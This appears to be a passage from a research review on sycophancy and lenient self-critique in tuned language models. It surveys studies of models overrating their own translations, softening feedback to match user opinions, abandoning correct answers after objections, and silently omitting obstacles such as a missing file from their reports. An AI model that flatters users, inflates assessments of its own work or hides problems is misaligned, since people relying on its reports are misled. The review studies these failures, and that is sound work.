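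The clearest pattern is on school maths, where all three Llama 2 models got worse with tuning. A random answer from the tuned 70B model was right 42.5% of the time, but the answer it chose was right only 36.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones should average about 42.5%, so something biased this model's choices towards wrong answers. The scoring may be part of the explanation. When a model's choice was unreadable, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst candidate. Unreadable choices were usually under 5%, but the rule could matter more for a base model that struggles with the format, and it may have contributed to the −16.9 for Llama 2 7B.

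This test measures a model's ability to judge its own answers but not its reluctance to criticise them. The model has to choose an answer, and it could choose correctly even if it would rate them all excellent. If a tuned Llama model wrote gentler critiques than its base version, these results would give little reason to attribute the difference to a general loss of ability, except perhaps for Llama 2 on maths. The results also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, because the tuned models had both.

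Jiang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is partly responsible for the poor choices. They tested two models from Google's Flan family, which had learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of only predicting the next token. On TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, the answers these models chose beat random ones by 4.2 to 6.0 points. The Flan models also had different training data, so the way they learned may not be the cause. Saunders and colleagues got consistently positive gaps from ordinary next-token models, perhaps because they trained the models to judge answers, whereas Jiang and colleagues relied on examples in the prompt.

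### Critiques that follow the user's opinion

Sharma and colleagues tested whether assistants change their written feedback on a text when the user expresses an opinion of it. The texts were solutions to maths problems, 300 arguments that GPT-3.5 wrote with instructions to include a logical error, and 400 poems by AI models. Five tuned assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat) commented on each text first without knowing what the user thought, then again after the user claimed to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original.

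Sharma and colleagues found that, in all three kinds of text, feedback became more positive when the user liked or had written the text and more negative when the user disliked it. Their summary score is the share of comments that became more positive under the favourable prompts minus the share that did under the unfavourable ones. If those shares were 80% and 30%, the score would be 50 points. A slightly warmer comment counts the same as a complete reversal, and the score measures only tone, so we can't infer from a high score that the assistant named fewer faults.

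The faults a model names can also change with the user's opinion. Claude 2 was given an argument explaining why the sun looks white from space and yellow from the ground. It called the argument a strong scientific one when the user said they liked it, but when the user said they disliked it, Claude 2 said that it "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight contains a true mix of all visible wavelengths. Sunlight does contain them all, so the harsher critique was less accurate. If a base model named more faults than its tuned version, we would have to check that those faults were real.

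All five assistants had preference tuning, and earlier sections described how raters and reward models favour agreement with the user. That doesn't imply that tuned models are gentle critics in general, or of their own work. Someone who says "I wrote this poem" gives the assistant a reason to be kind. When the assistant wrote the poem, the user has no pride at stake and may well want to hear about its faults. If the user doubts the work, an agreeable model may agree that it is flawed, as in the retractions described earlier.

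People are often polite about other people's work and modest about their own, and a model could learn both habits from human text. In the ownership-bias experiments, when the user expressed no opinion, tuned models gave less credit to an answer in the user's message than to the same answer in their own turn. So kindness towards a user's poem and leniency towards the model's own work could have different causes. Preference tuning doesn't necessarily reward gentleness if raters are comparing critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained its fault-finding model CriticGPT this way.

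Four of the five assistants had each written 100 of the poems, so each of those four sometimes judged its own work without being told. Sharma and colleagues break down their results by type of text but not by author. A breakdown by author could show whether the assistants critiqued their own poems more gently. A fuller experiment would vary who wrote the text, who the prompt says wrote it, and what the user thinks of it.

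### Scoring their own translations

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring the number and severity of the faults that models name in their own work. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B translate 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The model then listed the errors in each of its translations and labelled them as minor or major. Each minor error took 1 point off the translation's score and each major error took off 5, to a minimum of −25. The model revised the translation using its own feedback, for up to ten rounds, and kept a revision only if its own score for the translation improved.

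Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the score a model gives its own translation minus the true score, averaged over the translations. They mostly estimated the true score with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation. By that measure, all six models overrated their own translations, and the bias grew with repeated refinement. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the other four. For three of the models, a graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba at the start and end of refinement.

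| Model | Self-bias, first translation | Self-bias after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-4's initial 8.1 roughly equals overlooking one major and three minor errors in every translation. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality after ten rounds of revision.

One sentence GPT-4 translated was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. It scored this translation −11, the same as the human score. Two revisions later, the translation still had the same mistakes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now found no errors.

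The growth in bias may not mean that the models became more lenient, because keeping only the revisions that score higher can also produce it. If the first translation and ten revisions were all equally good, and the model's scores had normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring translation would be overrated by about 8 points on average, with no change in leniency. In the table, the bias grew by 6.5 points for GPT-4 and 8.0 for Gemini. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that selection alone can have an effect of this size. When Mixtral picked the best of 32 translations by its own scores, with no revisions, its bias was 18.5, compared with 12.4 for a single translation.

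The bias on the first translation doesn't have this problem, but it could come from inability. A model that misunderstands a Yoruba sentence will probably mistranslate it and then see nothing wrong. When a program that could see the reference translation gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of its errors in the sentence about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and −1 after two. So GPT-4 could write a better translation but lacked an accurate critique. This doesn't show whether it had missed the errors or had noticed them and let them pass.

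A paraphrasing test gives some evidence that models favour their own text. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 100 translations by another system more harshly than BLEURT did. After they paraphrased those translations, their scores became more generous relative to BLEURT's, because the quality had fallen but they rated the paraphrases as better. Poor Yoruba alone would not obviously explain why a model scored the originals too harshly and its own paraphrases more generously. But paraphrasing can also make a text smoother, and smooth text may hide errors from any reader. Having each model score the other's paraphrases would help to show whether the models favour their own text or smoother text in general.

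The better model also looked more lenient in another task, where models had to write a text using about 30 given concepts and then list any they had left out. GPT-4 was more biased than GPT-3.5 in the early rounds. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 having missed only a few concepts, which were hard to detect, while GPT-3.5 had missed many. They did not compare any model with its base version, so their results can't show how much of the bias comes from tuning.

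### Obstacles that models don't mention

Models can also fail to report problems when nobody has asked for a critique. For example, a model that can't find a file it needs might finish the task some other way without reporting that the file was missing.

An omission like this may do more harm than a generous score to the person relying on the work, but it is weaker evidence of lenient self-critique. When a model calls a faulty answer correct, we can check that judgement against the truth. If it doesn't mention a missing file, it may have lost track of the file, thought it unimportant or kept its report short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that its new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and part of that reduction could come from shorter reports, which leave more out. Asking the model afterwards whether anything had blocked its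 work would help distinguish these explanations from reluctance to report a problem, since a model that is hiding one should be more likely to deny it.

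## Are tuned models less willing to change their answers?

Tuned models are less likely than base models to change their answers when nobody objects, but they seem more likely to change them when a user does. In the most careful test on factual questions, tuned models gave up right answers much more often than base models did. A larger study, mainly of moral verdicts, found that base models usually change their answers after objections too, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour comes from tuning.

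A user can neutrally ask a model to check its answer, object without giving a reason ("Are you sure?"), or object and name another answer. The neutral request comes closest to testing self-critique, because a user who objects also tells the model what they think. In each case, studies have to count corrected mistakes separately from right answers changed to wrong ones.

### A neutral request to check

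Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. On revision, it fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

so revision helps only if f is more than a/(1 − a) times s. A model that starts at 50% gains if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on school maths problems in 2023, with 21 right answers for every wrong one. It would have had to be 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

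In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four chat models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. Nobody told the models whether their answers were right. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two rounds |
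| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every model ended up less accurate on both tests. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 25.5 points from 62%, so it must have changed at least 41% of its right answers to wrong ones.

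The models could often find a better answer when they revised only wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop revision at a right answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Part of that gain comes from having fewer options to choose from once one is ruled out. But the researchers conclude that the models mainly lacked the ability to judge which answers needed changing.

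Some of the prompts weren't neutral. GPT-3.5 was asked to "find problems" with its answer, which presupposes that there are some. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama 2 still fell to 41.5% with that wording. The milder request therefore prevented nearly all of the drop in the stronger model but not in the weaker one.

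These models are old, and there is less evidence on newer ones. In the trivia experiment from the first section, Gemma 3 27B judged only 2% of its correct answers to be wrong. The published rates imply that it changed about half of its wrong answers when it answered again, though not necessarily to correct ones. Gemma looks more selective than the 2023 models, but it is one mid-sized open model, and trivia differs from maths. All the models here are tuned, so none of these results shows how a base model would respond to the same request.

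### How much should an objection count?

An objection without a reason is still some evidence that an answer is wrong if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then quadruples the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that gave its answer a 95% chance of being right should lower that to 83% and keep the answer, while a model that started at 60% should drop to 27% and reconsider.

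Some yielding is reasonable, so a good test has to measure how firmly the model held its answer before the user objected. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made this central to their study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there are four base models. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets, including MMLU.

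In one part of the study, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and read off the probability of each answer letter. They compared the model's original answer with the one the sentence named, using natural logarithms:

gap₀ = log p₀(original answer) − log p₀(named answer)

gap(s) = log p(original answer | s) − log p(named answer | s)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

Here p₀ is the probability without the sentence s. The gap is the original answer's lead, and the push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. A flip occurs when the named answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

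For example, suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer, B, 10%, while a tuned model gives them 98% and 0.2%. The right answer leads by log 8, or 2.1, in the base model and by log 490, or 6.2, in the tuned model. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds toward B by 2.5 in both models, the base model switches to B, while the tuned model still favors the right answer by 3.7. Counting switches would make the tuned model look more resistant, even though the claim shifted both models' log-odds equally.

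The real models behaved similarly. Post-training multiplied the median lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up by about 2 to 20, depending on lineage and dataset, while accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 3 percentage points. The released models gave their top answers a median probability of at least 0.89 but got only 57% to 71% of MMLU questions right. The firmer tuned models flipped less often than their base versions because their leads were larger, not because the claims affected them less. Even the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had smaller leads than the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version.

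Every base model deferred mildly to claims in the prompt. Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how strongly, then chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction of the difference was the same in the base models and their released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning a letter ("One of the listed options is B") also raised that letter's probability. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention, and a professor or the user added roughly one logit, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. After tuning, that addition grew to between two and four logits in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, while the Llama 3.1 lineage stayed close to its base.

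### When the user objects afterwards

In the other part of the study, the model answered first, and the user then replied either "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" or "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. Yao and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly, and sorted them into fifths by how firmly it held the answer.

| MMLU | Bare objection, least firm fifth | Bare objection, firmest fifth | Named alternative, firmest fifth |
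| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | At most 20% abandoned, but more for Qwen2.5 | Close to 0% | From 0% (Mistral) to about half (Llama 3.1) |
| Released models | More than 50% abandoned | 6% to 52% | From about a quarter (Qwen2.5) to all (OLMo-2) |

The base models largely did not give in to a bare objection, but every tuned checkpoint did to some degree. The firmer a tuned model's answer was, the less often it gave in. Tuned models had more trouble resisting when the user named an alternative. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it flipped 12% to 52% of their right answers. When it came as a reply to the model's answer, it flipped 61% to 100%, and most tuned models were not much less likely to give up firmer answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's claim as evidence would yield less on answers it was more sure of.

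Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception. It still changed nearly all its least firm answers when the user named an alternative, but it kept its firmest answers more often than its base version did. How tuned models respond to disagreement can therefore depend on how certain they are.

This comparison includes only three base models, because OLMo-2's base version stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Yao and colleagues also tested a neutral follow-up, "Please give your final answer", but they report no abandonment rates for it, so some of the tuned models' changes could have happened without an objection. The missing rates matter less for the base models, which seldom changed their answers even under a bare objection.

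The study also leaves out answers that were wrong to begin with. A tuned model that yields to every objection would also abandon many of its mistakes, which a user who objected for good reason would welcome. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, but reasoning may not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and reports that such models frequently agree with users' wrong suggestions.

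### Planted verdicts

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much larger collection of checkpoints (741 from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining) and reached a different conclusion. They found that models in most lineages already yielded before any post-training.

Each trial gives the model a short first-person account, such as one in which the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then states an opinion, makes a bare challenge or says something neutral about having looked at the question again that evening, and the model gives a second verdict. A flip is a second verdict that differs from the planted one. Huang and Cai define capitulation as the flips that pressure adds:

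capitulation = P(flip | objection) − P(flip | neutral remark)

averaged over the two planted verdicts.

Base models often drop a planted verdict without any pressure. At the end of the first stage of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, the mean flip probability after the neutral remark was 0.46. An opposing opinion raised it by 0.24, to about 0.70. Without the neutral remark for comparison, a researcher might have attributed all 0.70 to the user's pressure.

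If the planted verdict had no influence on the second one, the flip probability would average 0.5. An average of 0.46 means the model was only 8 percentage points more likely to answer "wrong" after a planted "wrong" than after a planted "acceptable". The planted verdict had so little influence that a flip did not require the model to revise a judgment of its own.

By the end of OLMo-3 7B's base training, an opposing opinion added 0.54 to the flip probability. The neutral remark controls for instability, so instability alone can't explain the extra flips. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first public checkpoint, while Apertus 8B scored only 0.10 as a base model and 0.30 on release. Across 29 lineages, the score typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the base model and the released one.

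Tuning had a larger effect on which accounts a model yielded on. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94, but the Instruct model's only from 0.49 to 0.60. Huang and Cai also tried to predict how strongly each released model would respond to an opposing opinion on each account. For six released models on the moral accounts, knowing the base model's response removed at most 15% of the prediction error left after accounting for its unpressured answers. Two tuned models with the same average can therefore fail on different questions, and those failures may not come from the base model.

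### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measure different kinds of change. Yao and colleagues test whether a model gives up a correct answer that it chose itself. Huang and Cai plant both verdicts on every account, so one of them contradicts what the model would have said. When a user objects to that one, a flip may return the model to its own view. A flip may also correct a mistake, since Huang and Cai count changes in both directions.

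Moral verdicts are probably easier to move as well. The user's opinion is more relevant to whether an act was acceptable than to a question with a fixed answer, and a model that finds both verdicts plausible needs only a small shift to change its answer. The capitulation rates above are for moral accounts, but Huang and Cai also repeated the test with factual claims at selected checkpoints. There too, a released model's pattern of yielding was far closer to its own preceding checkpoint's than to its base model's.

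Huang and Cai find more capitulation in base models, and their control turn can't explain this result. They subtract the flips that follow a neutral remark, which lowers an unstable model's score, so without the control their base models would appear to capitulate even more. The lack of such a control matters more when interpreting Yao and colleagues' tuned models, whose abandonment rates include any changes that would have happened anyway.

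The number of possible answers may explain much of the disagreement. When there are only two, a user who says "I don't think your answer is right" also reveals which answer they prefer, which isn't the case with four. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without naming an alternative, except on the one dataset with two options per question. When the user did name an alternative, the Llama 3.1 base model abandoned about half of its correct answers, regardless of how confident it had been in them. So base models can change their answers when an objection points to a particular alternative, and tuning seems to make models change them even when it doesn't.

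The base models also differ. OLMo-3's capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps of its developers introducing the instruction data mentioned in the first section. Yao and colleagues tested older models, which may have been trained on less of this kind of data. If so, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a base model.

### Do base models "barely cave"?

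In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on seven kinds of misleading cue. Two of the cues bear on self-critique, although the study left out "Are you sure?" challenges. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the researchers plant a wrong answer in an earlier assistant turn, and nobody objects to it.

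They conclude that base models mostly ignore such cues. Their main comparison uses raw counts, such as 11 flips for the Llama 3.1 base model against about 5,950 for the tuned one. But the base models also had far fewer eligible questions. A question was eligible only if the model got it right without the cue and then, with the cue, either kept its answer or moved to the wrong one. The table converts the published counts into rates.

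| Family | Countable questions, base as a share of tuned | Followed the user's wrong suggestion, base | Followed the user's wrong suggestion, tuned | Followed a wrong answer in its own turn, base | Followed a wrong answer in its own turn, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0% | 34% | 1% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 2% | 14% | 0% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 8% | 37% | 3% | 67% |
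| OLMo-2 7B | 34% | 7% | 43% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 25% | 13% | 95% | 28% |

In four families the difference between base and tuned models remains very large. But the low number of countable questions suggests that the prompts did not elicit the base models' knowledge. On MMLU, the Llama 3.1 base model had only a quarter as many countable questions as the tuned version, yet Yao and colleagues measured almost equal accuracy for the two, at 64% and 67%. A model that gave the same letter to every question would be right about a quarter of the time and would never change its answer. The base models may have behaved similarly, which would make them appear unaffected by every cue.

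Qwen2.5 was the base model that handled the format best and also the one that followed the cues. Gupta and colleagues treat it as an outlier and note that its developers used earlier chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Alternatively, base models may follow cues whenever a prompt gets them to answer properly. Yao and colleagues' results partly support this, since base models were often more likely than tuned ones to switch to an answer the user had suggested on their prompts.

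The results in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, but they probably describe tuned models, not base models. After the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", Gemma 3 4B dropped 40.7% of its right answers and Llama 3.2 3B dropped 51.7%. Yao and colleagues cite this as evidence that base models abandon about half of their answers, which appears to be a misreading. Genadi and colleagues use "base" for a model without their intervention, and the sample replies ("You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies") are typical of chat models. Some doubt remains because Genadi and colleagues don't name the exact checkpoints.

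They also report changes in both directions, which Yao and colleagues do not. Here are the results for Gemma 3 4B on TruthfulQA.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 31% |
| Right | Wrong | 21% |
| Wrong | Right | 11% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36% |

After an objection such as "Are you sure?", Gemma changed about 40% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 23% of its wrong ones. It started with roughly equal numbers of each, so the objection made it less accurate overall. Someone who looked only at how often it changed its answers might wrongly conclude that it was good at finding its own mistakes.

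### Confident until somebody objects

Two of these experiments tested the same tuned version of OLMo-2 7B. Gupta and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the model's own turn, on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and it kept 99% of them when nobody objected. Yao and colleagues let the model give its own correct answers and then had the user name a wrong one, and the model dropped all of its firmest answers.

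The other three tuned models in both studies fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 and Mistral followed 73% and 67% of the planted answers, and changed nearly all their firmest answers when the user named an alternative. Qwen2.5 followed 28% of the planted answers and changed about a quarter of its firmest. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that holding on and giving way can go together. A model that tends to go along with whichever answer came last in the conversation would do both.

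That would also explain how a model can strongly favor an answer and still give it up easily. In the chat format, Mistral Instruct's top answer led the runner-up by roughly 14 to 16 logits, or odds of more than a million to one. Yet the model reversed nearly all of its answers when a user simply said "I think the answer is B." No realistic estimate of a user's reliability could justify a swing of that size. Either the original odds did not reflect real certainty, or the objection shifted the model from answering the question to accommodating the user.

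For choices between two options, Kumaran and colleagues compared the effect of advice with the effect it should have under Bayes' rule. If an adviser is right with probability r, the advice should shift the log-odds of an answer by log(r/(1 − r)), upwards if the adviser agrees and downwards by the same amount if not. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. All three also shared the bias towards their own answers described earlier for Gemma, so the same model can be overconfident when it reviews its work alone and too doubtful when someone criticises it.

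A model may still represent the right answer internally after a user's doubt leads it to give a different one. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text, and Genadi and colleagues identified some that focused on the user's expression of doubt. Llama 3.2 abandoned 51.7% of its right answers before these heads were adjusted and 25.0% after. A random adjustment lowered the share to 42.7%, so part of the improvement wasn't specific to the targeted adjustment. The targeted adjustment had a smaller effect on Gemma 3, lowering the share from 40.7% to 34.4%.

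*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) provides stronger evidence of this kind. In twelve open models from five developers, the same few attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, whether the model was assessing the statement alone or under pressure to agree with a user. When the researchers disabled these heads in Gemma 2 2B, it agreed with 81% of wrong claims, up from 28%, while its factual accuracy stayed at about 70%. A model can therefore detect an error and still not object to it.

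Further tuning can also make a model less likely to give way. The same paper reports that when Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 with new preference tuning, agreement with wrong claims fell tenfold, although the attention heads that carry the signal remained. Tuned models differ widely in how readily they give way, so knowing that a model was preference-tuned is not enough to predict how it will respond to an objection.

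## Which training stage is responsible?

Preference tuning can make a model agree with users more or less than it did after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), depending on the preference pairs the developer uses. In most of the open models that researchers have followed through training, much of the agreement was present before preference tuning. There is almost no stage-by-stage evidence on models' leniency towards their own answers. The closest experiment trained one model to judge its own answers in three different ways, but it rewarded correct verdicts rather than the verdicts people prefer.

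### Three ways to train the same judge

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same seven tasks, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Three of the tasks involve self-critique in its simplest form. The model answers a school maths problem or a trivia question (with or without retrieved documents), then judges its answer in response to the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included right and wrong answers that Qwen had written, each with the correct verdict. In the other four tasks, the model picks a label, and its confidence is the probability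 of that label relative to the other valid labels.

Xie and colleagues expect SFT to produce well-calibrated confidence, and GRPO and DPO to exaggerate it. A yes-or-no verdict shows why. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, an answer has a chance q of being right, and the model says "Yes" with probability p. On average, SFT minimises

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. A model that can't do better than 60% learns to say "Yes" 60% of the time.

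Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict maximises

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

This rises linearly with p when q is above 0.5, so the best policy is always to say "Yes" in that case and always to say "No" when q is below 0.5. The penalty for moving away from the starting model could limit the change in p, but its weight here was only 0.001.

DPO gives a similar result by another route. If the correct verdict is the preferred one in every pair, the DPO loss is lowest when

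odds of "Yes" after training = odds before training × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

At the β of 0.05 used here, the exponent is 20. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the power of 20 is about 3,300, so the model should become almost certain that it is right. An answer with a 40% chance should get an almost certain "No". Both algorithms should exaggerate doubt as well as confidence, which is different from making the model lenient.

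| | Original model | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all seven tasks | 78% | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Calibration error, all seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| AUROC, all seven tasks | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| AUROC, the three self-critique tasks | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.777 |
| Trivia without documents: answers right | 54% | 53% | 54% | 53% |
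| Trivia without documents: average confidence | 72% | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| Trivia without documents: calibration error | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.191 | 0.172 |

SFT did best on both calibration and error detection. GRPO left detection unchanged overall and slightly improved it on the model's own written answers. DPO made detection worse, mainly on the maths problems, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. The model got 94% of those problems right, so the AUROC there depends on how it ranked a few errors. DPO slightly improved AUROC on trivia without documents.

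The best indication of leniency is the average confidence in the table, which I calculated from the published results for groups of answers. The original model was lenient about its trivia answers, with an average confidence of 72%, although only 54% were right. All three kinds of training removed nearly all of that excess, and GRPO left the model slightly too strict. The calibration error that remained after GRPO and DPO came mostly from confidence that was too extreme. After GRPO, the model's confidence was near zero for the less confident half of its answers, although 14% to 44% of the answers in each of those groups were right.

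Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy. That can't explain the result on trivia, where accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The model seems to have learned to say "No" more readily.

Exaggerated confidence still makes a checker's strictness hard to adjust in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31% with the original model, and from 2% to 84% with the SFT version.

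The experiment is weaker evidence about training stages than it seems. Qwen3 4B Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT came last here and corrected earlier training. It also explicitly taught the model to judge its own answers, whereas ordinary SFT data contains few corrections. The DPO pairs didn't reflect human taste, since the preferred verdict was always the correct one. The results suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning don't make a model lenient if they reward correct verdicts, but they don't show what happens when raters dislike admissions of error.

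### Confident errors through the stages

Huang and colleagues tracked a Llama 3.1 8B model from its base version through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. SFT made the model's predictions less spread out. Preference tuning then widened the gap between its top choice and the alternatives, even when the top choice was wrong.

One proposed cause is the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. In the yes-or-no example, disagreement between labels limits this gap, because similar answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If one answer is always preferred, the gap has no limit.

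Their own DPO runs suggest that this matters mainly in long training. When they trained a Mistral 7B Instruct model further, the number of near-certain errors it made on 22,267 questions rose from 1,615 to 1,630 after one pass through the data, and to 2,409 after eight passes. OLMo 3's developers used one pass. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3.1, DPO raised the count from 102 to 132. In Qwen3 8B, the top choice's lead didn't keep growing. Preference tuning can therefore add to a model's confidence in its errors, but the size of the effect varies a lot. These results cover only the probabilities of first answers, and a model might still reject such an answer when asked to check it.

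### Agreement that is present before preference tuning

Researchers have studied the stages in more detail for agreement with users, which is a related behaviour but a poor substitute for self-approval.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the published checkpoints of three open models on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal, using maths and medical questions. The opinion benchmark measures how often a model sides with a user who describes their views and asks it to choose between two positions (50% is neutral). ELEPHANT measures how often a model flatters people who ask for advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

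| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
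| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four increases were in OLMo 3. The largest increase after SFT came from RL with checkable rewards, which added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

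I think the table supports that conclusion for these three models, but the 92% figure makes the case look stronger than it is. The figure includes whatever score the models already had before SFT, and on SycEval all three SFT checkpoints scored lower than their base models. SmolLM3's drop came from an intermediate training stage, which lowered the score to 25% before SFT raised it to 53%. On the opinion questions, the 92% figure also includes the 50% that a neutral model would score. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later agreement, and DPO contributed about a third of the rise from the base model.

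The base models' high SycEval scores may partly come from the prompt. Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript in which the words "Revised Answer:" follow the user's rebuttal. Those words imply that the answer changes, so a model that continues text will probably write a different one.

The ELEPHANT averages also hide a change in manner. Some of the questions come from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and Yang and colleagues used posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. After DPO, the share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84% for OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% for Tülu 3. The summary score leaves this measure out. DPO also reduced the share of OLMo 3's replies that accepted the writer's framing, from 88% to 71%. So OLMo 3 became less direct but more likely to challenge the premise, and a study of tone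 alone would have missed the second change.

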